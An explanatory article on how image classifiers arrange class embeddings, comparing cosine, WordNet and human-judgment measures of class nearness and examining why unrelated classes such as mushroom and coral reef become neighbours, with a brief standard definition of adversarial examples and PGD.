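# Why unrelated classes can lie close together in an image network's representation, and what this means for interpolation attacks

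## What a class embedding is and how nearness between classes is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, from golden retrievers to garbage trucks. As the network learns to tell these classes apart, each class gets a direction inside the network, and some directions lie closer together than others. Most neighbouring classes are related, such as two breeds of terrier, but a network can also place a mushroom beside a coral reef. Whether an attacker could then easily turn a picture of one into a picture of the other, by moving between them in small steps (interpolation), depends on what "close" means. People use the word for at least three different things.

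### From pixels to an answer

ResNet-18 is a small, widely used image classifier. It receives a photograph, say of a mushroom, as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which is about 150,000 numbers. The network's layers transform these numbers one after another, and the 512 numbers that remain just before the final layer are the representation, h.

The last layer does very little. It holds one further list of 512 numbers for each class, the class vector w_c (also "class embedding"). For each class it multiplies w_c and h entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the inner product, is the score or logit of the class:

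z_c = w_c · h

Many networks also add a constant b_c for each class, the bias. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If there are only three classes, with scores of 6 for mushroom, 4 for coral reef and 1 for garbage truck, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%, so the prediction is "mushroom".

Everything the last layer stores about mushrooms is in a single list of numbers, which anyone with the model file can read without showing the network an image. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied the last layer for this reason in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Elsewhere in a network, researchers first have to find the directions that represent concepts, and that search introduces its own errors.

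Vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches, end the same way. They process one extra "class token" alongside the patches, and its final state serves as h. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) treat each class vector as a prototype of its class, the pattern that raises the probability of that class when it is present in h.

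### Class vectors and class means

There is another obvious way to give a class a place in the representation: run all its images through the network and average the results. This average is the class mean,

μ_c = (1/n) Σ_i h(x_i),

where x_1 to x_n are the images of class c. A class vector comes out of training as a set of weights, while a class mean is a summary of data, and nothing in the definitions forces the two to agree.

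Under some conditions, the class vectors line up with the class means. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of networks on seven datasets and continued training long after the networks had fitted nearly every training image. They subtracted the average of all the representations from each class mean, and found that the class vectors and these centred means converged to the same arrangement, up to scale. This convergence is one part of what they named neural collapse. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) relies on this result and uses class vectors as a practical stand-in for the geometry of the means.

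Large networks often fall outside those conditions. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) point out in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* that the theory assumes zero training error, equal numbers of images per class and no more classes than dimensions, whereas ImageNet-21K, a common training set, has 21,841 classes of very uneven size. They therefore tested whether class vectors from such training still represent their classes. For five networks, they discarded the bias and the length of each class vector and classified images by angle alone. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point from a starting level of 81 to 83%, so the direction of a class vector carries nearly all the information the last layer uses.

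However, the same work found that class vectors and averaged image representations occupy regions of the space so distinct that a small network could tell the two apart with 99.75% accuracy. The neighbourhoods of the class vectors also matched those of the class names in a text model better than the neighbourhoods of the averages did, even with 50 images in each average. A class vector is therefore a good guide to the direction of a class, but it does not represent a typical image of that class.

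Some models have no classification layer. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match photographs with captions. To classify with CLIP, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a mushroom", and passes it through the text encoder to get the class vector. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the result as a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates, with no bias and with h and every class vector scaled to length 1. Because these class vectors come from words, a close match with the meanings of the classes is less surprising than it would be in a network trained on images and bare labels.

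DINOv2, from Meta, learned from images without labels or captions, so it provides neither class weights nor text. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, represent each class by the average of DINOv2's representations of its images. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, train a new classification layer on top of the frozen model and take the class vectors from that layer. The two methods are not interchangeable, because an average shows where the images of a class lie, whereas the trained layer captures what separates them from images of other classes.

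### Angle, distance and the choice of origin

The standard measure of nearness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when u and v point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, ‖u − v‖. For vectors of length 1, both measures always rank pairs the same way, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). The rankings can differ when the vectors have unequal lengths. Cosine rankings can also differ from each other when the vectors are measured from different origins.

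Suppose a network represents images in only two dimensions and has three classes, with means at (3, 1) for mushroom, (9, 2) for coral reef and (3, 3) for garbage truck. The overall mean is (5, 2), and subtracting it moves the class means to (−2, −1), (4, 0) and (−2, 1).

| Pair | Cosine | Cosine after centring | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom, coral reef | 0.99 | −0.89 | 6.1 |
| mushroom, garbage truck | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
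| coral reef, garbage truck | 0.84 | −0.89 | 6.1 |

By raw cosine, the mushroom's nearest neighbour is the reef. After centring, it is the truck, and the reef lies in almost the opposite direction from the mushroom. The result changes because raw cosine measures angles from the origin, while centred cosine measures them from the mean of the classes. Centring shifts all three points equally, so the Euclidean distances between them stay the same.

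This matters most for class means. In many networks h has no negative entries, so no two means can have a cosine below 0, and a large component shared by all classes can obscure the differences between them. Using only three classes exaggerates the effect, because when centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(C − 1) for C classes. This is −0.5 for three classes but only −0.001 for 1,000. A typical pair of ImageNet classes should therefore have a centred cosine near 0.

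The origin also matters for class vectors because the network's probabilities do not depend on it. Subtracting the same vector from every w_c lowers every score by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the three points above are class vectors and an image has h = (1, 1), the scores are 4, 11 and 6 before centring and −3, 4 and −1 after it, so the probabilities are the same. Two networks could therefore agree on every image and still have different nearest neighbours by raw cosine. The problem is probably modest in practice, because a step of plain gradient descent on the usual training loss changes the class vectors by amounts that cancel out across classes, so their average is unlikely to grow much. Still, a published list of "nearest classes" is of little use without the class vectors and the origin used to compare them.

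### Three meanings of "close"

Someone who says that a network places mushrooms and reefs close together may mean that the two class vectors form a small angle, that a particular photograph of a mushroom and one of a reef have nearly the same h, or that some photograph lies near the decision boundary, where the two classes tie for the highest score. Any one of these can be true without the others, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show this.

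Let the class vectors be (10, 1) for mushroom and (10, −1) for reef. Their cosine is 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. An image with h = (1, 5) scores 15 for mushroom and 5 for reef, and softmax gives mushroom 99.995%. The class vectors are close, yet the image is nowhere near the boundary. To put a number on that: the difference w_a − w_b is perpendicular to the boundary between classes a and b, so the distance from h to the boundary is

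|z_a − z_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖,

which here is 10/2 = 5.

Now let the class vectors be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are as far apart in angle as two vectors can be. The boundary is the line where the first coordinate is zero. An image at (0.01, 5) lies almost on this line. Its scores are 0.01 and −0.01, so the network gives the two classes nearly equal probability. An image at (0.01, −5) is just as near the boundary, but the two images are ten units apart.

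With the same class vectors, two photographs can have nearly identical representations, such as (3, 5) and (3, 5.01), even though the class vectors are opposite. Both points are three units from the boundary, on the same side, so if one photograph shows a mushroom and the other a reef, the network will label both "mushroom". In general, images with the same h get the same score for every class, whatever the angles between the class vectors.

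All of these distances are measured between representations, and they are distinct from distances between pixels. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) gives examples of image pairs that look identical to a person but have very different representations, and of pairs that look nothing alike but have nearly the same representation.

### How far apart two classes are in meaning

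Judging whether two neighbouring classes are unrelated requires a measure of meaning that does not come from the network. Researchers usually use WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns in a tree of "is a" relations, with "entity" at the top. It is suitable because ImageNet took its classes from WordNet.

Filus and colleagues give the full path for coral reef: entity, physical entity, object, geological formation, natural elevation, ridge, reef, coral reef. This puts coral reef at depth 8, while garbage truck is at depth 12 and golden retriever at depth 18. The last entry that two classes' paths share, counting from the top, is their least common ancestor, and its depth is a first measure of how much the classes have in common. The least common ancestor of garbage truck and golden retriever is "whole", at depth 4, and that of garbage truck and coral reef is "object", at depth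 3.

Wu-Palmer similarity sets that depth against the depths of the two classes themselves. Wu and Palmer proposed it in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, as part of a method for choosing Chinese translations of English verbs. In the notation of *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011), with c3 for the least common ancestor and d for depth, it is

sim(c1, c2) = 2 d(c3) / (d(c1) + d(c2)).

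*Sample usage for wordnet*, from the documentation for the language toolkit NLTK, gives "carnivore" as the common ancestor of dog and cat, and 0.857 as their similarity. On the path for golden retriever, carnivore is at depth 12 and dog is at depth 14. With cat also at 14, the formula gives 24/28, or 0.857.

The measure is less reliable for classes that are far apart in the tree. Retriever and truck score 8/30, or 0.27, while truck and reef score 6/20, or 0.30. The truck is rated more similar to the reef than to the dog, although it shares a deeper ancestor with the dog, only because the reef's own path is short. Filus and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for common ancestors above depth 5, depth is unrelated to how similar two concepts are. WordNet can therefore show that two classes are closely related, but it is much less useful for measuring how unrelated two classes are.

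The larger weakness is that the tree records only one kind of relation. A rock beauty is a fish that lives on coral reefs. In the tree, the reef's path separates from the fish's after "object", at depth 3, which is also where it separates from the garbage truck's. By shared depth, the reef is no closer to the fish than to the truck. Resnik, in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, notes that cars are more closely *related* to gasoline than to bicycles, but more *similar* to bicycles. Similarity in this sense means being the same kind of thing, which is all that an "is a" tree records.

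Each class also has only one place in the WordNet tree, and that place can be odd. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) lists the classes nearest to "mushroom" by WordNet path and by the outputs of an image network. The network's list was all fungi, including bolete, agaric and stinkhorn. WordNet's list was cucumber, artichoke, cardoon, broccoli and cauliflower, evidently because this mushroom is classified there as a vegetable. Scoring the network against WordNet in this case would count five sensible neighbours as errors.

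Text embeddings can measure nearness between classes without the tree. The class names are passed through a language model or CLIP's text encoder, and nearness is the cosine between the resulting embeddings. These models learn from how people use words, so they can pick up that fish and reefs go together, but the cosine then mixes being alike with going together. Human ratings are the natural check, but they have the same problem unless the raters get careful instructions. *SimLex-999* (2014) concluded that no existing set of rated word pairs tested similarity properly, and introduced one built to separate similarity (car and bike) from association (car and petrol).

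Two image classes can be related in three distinct ways: they can look alike, be alike in meaning, or appear in the same photographs. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, compared the first two across all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Orchids and sunflowers are close in meaning because both are flowers, but they look quite different. Among pairs that looked alike but differed in meaning, the sharpest disagreements all paired "forest" with an animal, since photographs of the animal tend to have a forest-like background. The rank correlation between visual similarity and similarity in meaning, measured with WordNet, was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because visual similarity has no settled definition. The average agreement among their five visual measures was 0.17, compared with 0.89 among their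 five WordNet measures.

Because the network processes the whole photograph, it is easy to mistake co-occurrence for visual similarity. Vilas and colleagues removed the patches that showed the object and compared the remaining background patches with the class vectors. In the last block of the network, the correct class still scored highest out of 1,000 for 39% of those patches. The surroundings alone therefore carry a good deal of evidence for the class, and a class vector that responds to blue water will respond to it in pictures of both reefs and fish.

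The choice of distance measure can decide the result of an experiment. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes and measured how recognition changed with the distance between the two classes. Accuracy, averaged over 35 models, fell by 14.5 percentage points from the nearest classes to the furthest when distance was taken from the class vectors of ten classifiers. It fell and then rose when they used WordNet distance. Even for DINOv2 alone, accuracy fell by 10 points with class vectors from a newly trained layer but rose slightly when the images' representations were compared directly. They have not yet tested their distances against human judgments.

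### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that the network changes its answer although a person would not. In the formal definition that Stevinson and colleagues use, the attacker adds to an image x a change δ whose size may not exceed a limit ε. Under the most common measure of size, no single colour value may move by more than ε, for instance 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "coral reef" for a mushroom.

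Most attacks on a network whose weights the attacker knows are gradient-based. The attacker computes how the network's loss, a number that grows as the correct answer becomes less probable, would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then moves every pixel in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this many times:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss for the correct label y with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π limits each pixel's total change to ε. Stevinson and colleagues take 50 steps of ε/4 and restart five times. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen class and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that class.

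PGD doesn't require an image of the target class, and its result stays within ε of the original image. Interpolation between a mushroom image and a reef image continues until it reaches the second image, so at some point a person would also change their label. Past that point, the image is no longer an adversarial example, whatever label the network gives it.

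## How far nearness between classes follows meaning

Most classes in an image network have neighbours with related meanings. Deselaers and Ferrari found in 2011, before deep networks became standard in image recognition, that ImageNet categories with related meanings also tend to look alike. Bilal and colleagues showed in 2017 that image networks' mistakes follow the class hierarchy. Newer work measures the strength of this tendency, which depends a good deal on whether one looks at a class's closest neighbours or at the arrangement of all the classes.

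### The neighbourhoods of ten classifiers

For their experiment with pasted objects, Bersch and colleagues needed a distance between any two ImageNet classes that did not depend on the quirks of one network. They took the class vectors of ten trained classifiers, five of them vision transformers and five convolutional networks (an older design that scans an image with small filters). In each network m they computed, for every pair of classes,

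D_m(i, j) = 1 − cos(w_i, w_j).

These numbers are not directly comparable between networks, because the cosines may vary widely in one and little in another. So for each network they subtracted the average of all its dissimilarities and divided by their standard deviation. A value of −3 then means, in any network, that a pair is three standard deviations closer than the average pair. They averaged the ten sets of values and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They did not centre the class vectors first, so the choice of origin still affects the result somewhat, though averaging over ten networks probably reduces the effect.

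By this measure, the 15 nearest neighbours of "hen" are birds, those of "holster" are mostly weapons, and those of "coral reef" are mostly marine life. The exact order varies between networks, but the same broad groups recur.

Only the hen's neighbours are the same kind of thing as the hen. Holsters and guns are different kinds of things that go together, as are reefs and fish. All three neighbourhoods follow meaning if things that go together count as related in meaning, but only the hen's does if they must be the same kind of thing. Three examples are too few to show how many of the 1,000 classes have neighbours so clearly related to them.

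### Objects on other classes' backgrounds

Bersch and colleagues built their test images by erasing the main object from 1,137 photographs and using software to fill the holes with plausible background. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. For each background, they ranked the classes by distance from the erased object's class, then pasted in objects from across the ranking. If the erased object was a fish on a seabed, for example, another fish would count as near and a television as far. The main experiment used 260 of the backgrounds and nearly 954,000 composite images.

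All 35 models recognised the pasted object less often as the distance grew. Between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 furthest, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. The pasting could explain some of this drop, for instance if the cutouts from distant classes were harder to recognise. Bersch and colleagues therefore adjusted for the size and position of the object and for the average difficulty of each background and each cutout. This reduced the average drop from 14.5 points to about 10.

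Accuracy fell with distance on average, but on 76 of the 260 backgrounds it tended to rise. Class distance therefore predicts accuracy well over many scenes but poorly for any single scene. Nature scenes mostly produced the expected decline. The exceptions were more often rooms, streets and other human settings, and nobody yet knows why.

They also showed the models the backgrounds alone. Six representative models still named the erased object 13.3% of the time, where guessing would give 0.1%. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one. When the researchers shuffled the class labels among the backgrounds, that share was 2.9%. Some of the other wrong answers were reasonable too, such as "seashore" for a stretch of coast.

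Part of this result is arithmetic. Leaving biases aside, the scores of two classes can differ by at most

|z_a − z_b| ≤ ‖w_a − w_b‖ ‖h‖,

so two classes with nearly the same vector get nearly the same score from every image. A background that raises the score of the erased class will raise the scores of its neighbours as well, whatever they mean. The arithmetic does not guarantee that an empty background contains evidence for the erased class in the first place, and that is what the comparison with shuffled labels establishes. CLIP is a useful case here, because its class vectors come from text and played no part in the distances. Even so, about 20% of its wrong answers fell among the 25 nearest classes.

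### How circular the measure is

The main experiment raises a similar concern, because Bersch and colleagues derived the distance they call "semantic" from classifiers and then used it to predict how classifiers behave.

Eight of the ten classifiers used to calculate the distances were also among the 35 models tested. If this overlap caused the decline in accuracy, those eight should have declined the most. Their accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points, compared with 17.2 for six closely related models that were not used to calculate the distances and 13.3 for 21 models from other families.

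The researchers also ranked the composites by the class vectors of one classifier at a time. Seven of the eight overlapping models fell by 11.4 points on average when the composites were ranked by the model's own class vectors, and by 11.1 when they were ranked by those of other networks. The eighth, ResNet-101, fell by 24.3 points on its own ranking. But the other 34 models fell by 20.5 points on the same ranking, so the steeper fall comes from that ranking and not from testing a model on its own class vectors.

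Bersch and colleagues ran a harder test on networks that had learned without labels: DINOv2, its predecessor DINOv1, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. They took each network's class vectors from a newly trained layer. For comparison, they measured class distance in DINOv2 without that layer, by matching each image of one class to the most similar image of the other.

| Source of the class distances | Rank correlation with the ten-classifier distances | Change in accuracy from nearest to furthest (points) |
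|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers | 1.00 | −14.5 |
| New layer on DINOv1 | 0.25 | −8.1 |
| New layer on DINOv2 | 0.24 | −10.2 |
| New layer on MAE | 0.56 | −12.5 |
| DINOv2, best match between images | 0.43 | +2.2 |

These controls rule out the narrow form of the objection. The decline does not come from judging a model by its own class vectors, and it occurs in more than one family of networks.

Every distance that reproduces the decline comes from a layer trained to tell ImageNet's classes apart using ImageNet's labels. Distances from WordNet, from CLIP's text encoder and from direct comparison of images instead produce a fall followed by a rise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that classifiers share an arrangement of classes and that this arrangement affects how they respond to a scene, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement is based on meaning. Bersch and colleagues more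 or less concede this when they describe it as the structure that is useful for discriminating between classes.

Surprisingly, the middle column of the table shows that distances from the DINOv2 layer agree less well with the ten-classifier distances than the direct image comparison does, even though only the layer reproduces the decline. Two good classifiers can evidently arrange the same 1,000 classes quite differently. However, most of the half a million pairs behind each correlation are unrelated classes, whose order may be nearly random, so agreement about the nearest neighbours could be much higher than the overall correlation of 0.24.

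### Broad categories separate first

Watching a network's classes separate during training also shows how far they follow meaning. A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "dog" is for "bulldog". In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several networks on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and tracked their answers during training. They scored each answer twice, once for the exact class and once for the broad group. The groups were artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80). A terrier labelled "bulldog" counted as correct on the second score.

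Choosing among three groups is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so for a fair comparison the researchers also made three random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, took 6 passes through the training images to reach 95% of its final accuracy on the real groups, and 64 passes on the random groups.

The head start shrinks proportionally as the groups get narrower. With the animals split into two groups, the network needed 6 passes for real groups and 46 for random ones. With 18 groups, such as terriers and reptiles, it needed 48 and 114. The network thus learns the tree roughly from the top down. Malashin and colleagues suggest this happens because features shared by many classes, such as fur, get more training than features that matter to only a few. They also tested whether broad categories depend on the network's early layers or on blurry, large-scale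 patterns in the image, and found no support for either.

The trained ResNet-50 gave the exact class for 79% of test images and the right broad group for 97.7%. So 21% of its answers were wrong, but only 2.3% were in the wrong broad group, or about one mistake in nine. With the random groups, about six mistakes in ten were in the wrong group. This is probably the plainest evidence for the general rule that when a network confuses two classes, they usually belong to the same broad kind.

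Malashin and colleagues then compared distances in the network with distances in WordNet. They first reduced the representations to ten dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep nearby points close together. For each pair of classes, they measured how often an image of one lay within a given radius of some image of the other, and averaged this over many radii. They then correlated the resulting distances with the number of steps between the two classes in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly over the first five passes, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then began to fall. It was also higher in later layers, at 0.31 in the first block of ResNet-50 and 0.59 just before the final layer.

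A correlation of 0.6 means that WordNet distance accounts for a little over a third of the variation in network distance. That is substantial, but about 42% of all ImageNet pairs consist of one animal and one artefact, so a network that did little more than separate animals from artefacts might already produce a fair part of this correlation. The UMAP step also matters, because when the researchers used plain Euclidean distance on the original representations, their measure did not show the classes moving apart during training. The figure of 0.6 therefore can't simply be applied to cosines between class vectors.

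The late decay fits with neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues also described how, during collapse, the class means approach a simplex arrangement, in which the angle between every pair is equal and as large as possible. In a perfect simplex arrangement, no class has a near neighbour, related or unrelated. Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for 350 passes under the conditions that favour collapse. At the end, the class means still showed the broad groups, although more faintly than before. In this sense, classes remain near each other because collapse is incomplete, and how much of this nearness remains depends on how the network was trained.

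### Human judgments of similarity

Ordinary people's judgments of similarity may differ from the similarities in WordNet. Cognitive scientists often measure these judgments with the odd-one-out task, in which a person picks which of three photographs fits least well with the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. People don't have to rate similarity with a number, which they would do in different ways.

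A network can also pick the odd one out of three photographs, such as a candelabra shown with a cat and a dog. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, computed the cosine similarity between the representations of each pair and took the photograph outside the closest pair as the network's choice. They compared these choices with 1.46 million human ones from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Guessing would match the human choice 33% of the time. The highest achievable score is only about 67%, because people disagree with each other when the answer isn't obvious, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra.

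Across the models, accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly correlated with agreement with people, at 0.10. Making networks wider or deeper made no consistent difference to agreement, whereas the training data and the training objective did. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet did tend to score better on a version of the task in which the right answer came from the official categories of CIFAR-100, so people's choices evidently draw on more than those categories.

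Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation to each network's representation to bring it as close as possible to the human choices. The best networks, which had learned from image captions or from billions of labelled images, then reached 60 to 61.5% agreement, compared with about 64% for a model fitted directly to the human choices without any images. The networks represented food and animals well, but not sports equipment or objects associated with royalty, and those trained only on ImageNet did worst. A racket and a ball are related because people use them in the same game, which a photograph of either one alone barely shows.

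### Where networks go wrong

THINGS triplets are random, so they mix easy and hard comparisons. In a later study, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) separated them by collecting a new set of human choices, named Levels, with three kinds of triplet. In "broad" triplets, the images come from widely different categories. In "fine" triplets, all three belong to the same category. In "class boundary" triplets, two images show the same class and the third shows another. They measured agreement among the 473 participants by how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of the others (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, preprint of the same title).

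| Kind of triplet | Lowest-scoring network | Highest-scoring network | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Networks match people, or beat the average person, at telling one class from another. On broad categories, the lowest-scoring network, an ordinary vision transformer classifier, does barely better than guessing. Two general-purpose models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, do about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better.

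This result is compatible with the finding that networks learn broad categories first and end up with 97.7% accuracy on them. To get the broad group right, a network only has to keep every animal class separate from every artefact class. It does not have to place the animals near one another. A network at full neural collapse, for example, would label every training image correctly, and so would put every one in the right broad group too. Yet all its classes would be equally far apart, so its choice of the odd one out among three images from three different classes would be arbitrary. The usual training objective rewards separation regardless of which of two wrong classes lies nearer.

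When broad structure is weak, surface features can decide which classes end up close. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of finding the odd one out among a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. In most vision models the odd one out is the cat, because background colour and texture outweigh the fact that foxes and cats are both mammals. In one classifier, images of a buffalo, a spider and some grass lay close together. The Nature study likewise found lizards near certain plants and fruits that share their texture, colour or background. Pairs like the mushroom and the coral reef belong with these cases. The network easily tells them apart, but nothing in its training pushes them to opposite ends of the space.

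Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind such choices. They took 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices and 20 million simulated ones from VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each set, they fitted a model that describes every object by a few dozen properties, selected to best predict the choices. Raters who did not know which set a property came from labelled it as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food"), mixed or unclear. Semantic properties dominated in the human set, and visual or mixed ones in the network's. The similarities between objects in the two sets correlated at 0.55. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties, though CLIP did so less than the rest.

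Even properties that looked the same in people and in the network turned out to differ. Both sets included an animal property, which was consistently high for animals in the human set, but in VGG-16 was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh, perhaps because so many photographs show animals behind them. Mahner and colleagues found this only by comparing the two sets directly. They also tried the standard tools for interpreting networks, but these had made the network's property look like a clean match for "animal".

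Further training can change which classes lie close together, so the networks' design does not fix it. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted one large vision model to the THINGS choices, used it to generate ten million artificial odd-one-out answers for ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks further on these answers. Scores on the broad triplets rose to between 65.7 and 68.6%, above the 61.9% agreement among people. A network can exceed that figure by matching the majority more often than a typical person does. Images from different broad categories moved apart, and the lizards moved towards the other animals.

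At least some of the unrelated neighbours seem to be there because ordinary training never removed them, rather than because they help the network perform well. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reported a trade-off between matching human choices and remaining useful for other tasks, which suggested that the original arrangement might be helpful. The later method shows almost no such trade-off. In 32 of 40 tests in which a network had to learn new classes from a single example each, the retrained version did better than the original. It also did better, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on unaltered photographs that image networks tend to misclassify.

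## Which unrelated classes become neighbours, and what they share

The pairing of mushroom and coral reef comes from a study by Filus and colleagues, who name four odd pairs and suggest a cause for each. They trained eight networks (five convolutional networks, two vision transformers and one hybrid) on mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 600 photographs of each.

### From cosines to a tree of classes

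For each network, Filus and colleagues computed the cosine between every two class vectors and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. A hundred classes make 4,950 pairs, too many to inspect, so they kept only the strongest links. They first divided the classes into groups with a clustering algorithm, then built a maximum spanning tree for each group. This tree is the loop-free set of links that joins all the group's classes with the highest total similarity. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the pairs from most to least similar and keeping each link unless earlier links already connect the two classes. If all 100 classes form one group, the tree has 99 links.

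They then looked up the least common ancestor of each linked pair in WordNet and averaged the depths. They named the result Similarity Depth:

SD = (1/|E|) Σ_{(a,b)∈E} depth(LCA(a, b))

Here E is the set of links and LCA(a, b) is the least common ancestor of classes a and b. For comparison, they built trees in the same way from three WordNet similarity measures. They also included DINOv2 and CLIP, with class averages instead of class vectors.

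| Source of the similarities | Depth of a single tree | Depth with four clustering algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet (three measures) | 8.5 to 8.6 | 8.4 to 9.1 |
| Eight supervised networks | 7.1 to 7.6 | 6.7 to 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | 7.7 | 7.6 to 7.8 |
| CLIP | 7.8 | 7.6 to 7.9 |

On the path for golden retriever, depth 7 is "animal" and depth 9 is "vertebrate". On the path for garbage truck, depth 8 is "wheeled vehicle". So an average link joins two classes about as related as two animals or two wheeled vehicles.

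DINOv2 scored higher than all eight supervised networks on the single tree, which surprised Filus and colleagues because it learned without labels. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because it uses averages for DINOv2 and class vectors for the supervised networks.

Similarity Depth is also a poor measure of how many odd pairs a tree contains. Two breeds of dog share an ancestor at depth 14 or deeper. One link between dogs and one at depth 3, such as coral reef and garbage truck, average 8.5, which is as good as WordNet's own trees. Mini-ImageNet has more than ten breeds of dog, so a few clusters of dogs can offset many odd links elsewhere. The study gives no score for a random tree, so it is hard to know how much better than chance a score of 7.5 is.

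Filus and colleagues built a second set of trees from the networks' mistakes, linking the classes that each network confused most often. Deeper trees in the first set shared more links with this second set. The comparison covers only eight networks, but it suggests that the links are related to how the networks behave.

### Four odd pairs

To find out why a network links two classes, Filus and colleagues ran training photographs of both through it and compared each photograph's representation with the vector of the other class. In each class, the photograph with the highest cosine similarity supports the link most, and the one with the lowest supports it least. A person can then look for what the two highest-scoring photographs share that the two lowest-scoring ones lack.

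The classes **coral reef** and **rock beauty** (a reef fish) were linked in an EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network. Photographs often show both the fish and its reef. The photographs that supported the link least were a reef seen from a distance and a fish out of water, as expected if the shared underwater scene creates the link.

**Bolete and coral reef.** The same network linked the reef to the bolete, a kind of mushroom. Boletes often grow in clumps, as do the corals that make up a reef. Since the two aren't photographed together, the likely cause is the similar shape of the clumps.

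**Toucan and green mamba.** This link and the next came from MaxViT, the hybrid network. The bird and the snake both have green markings, and their photographs show similar surroundings. But the two classes are related, since both animals are vertebrates. Their shared ancestor is at depth 9, deeper than the average for the links.

**Robin and stage.** Filus and colleagues suggest that images of both classes often have sky in the background, and that some instruments on a stage resemble the branches robins perch on. They add that this link may point to a fault in how the network arranges its classes.

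Colour and texture also link related classes. In a third network, the arctic fox lay between the lion and the white wolf, apparently because its coat is brownish in summer and white in winter.

The four photographs suggest a cause but cannot prove one. They are the extremes among about a thousand, and any two photographs share many properties. Someone who already knows that the network links robins to stages will probably find something the pictures have in common. The reef and the rock beauty make the most convincing case, because the suspected cue is missing from both of the photographs that least support the link. Even there, photographs taken out of the water also differ in lighting, colours and background.

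### Links that the tree requires

Some of these pairs may not be close at all. A spanning tree must connect every class in its group, so even a class that is far from all the others gets linked to the nearest one. This requirement explains the meaningless links that Filus and colleagues noticed. They attributed the links to the "greedy nature" of Kruskal's algorithm, but the algorithm finds the best possible tree, and any other correct method would return the same tree unless there were ties.

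This could affect up to 49 of the tree's 99 links. A maximum spanning tree always contains the link from each class to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it would close a loop containing a weaker link from the same class, and swapping the two would improve the tree. Two classes can be each other's nearest neighbour, so 100 classes produce between 50 and 99 such links. The remaining links are bridges that join one group of classes to another, and the two classes a bridge connects may be far down each other's rankings.

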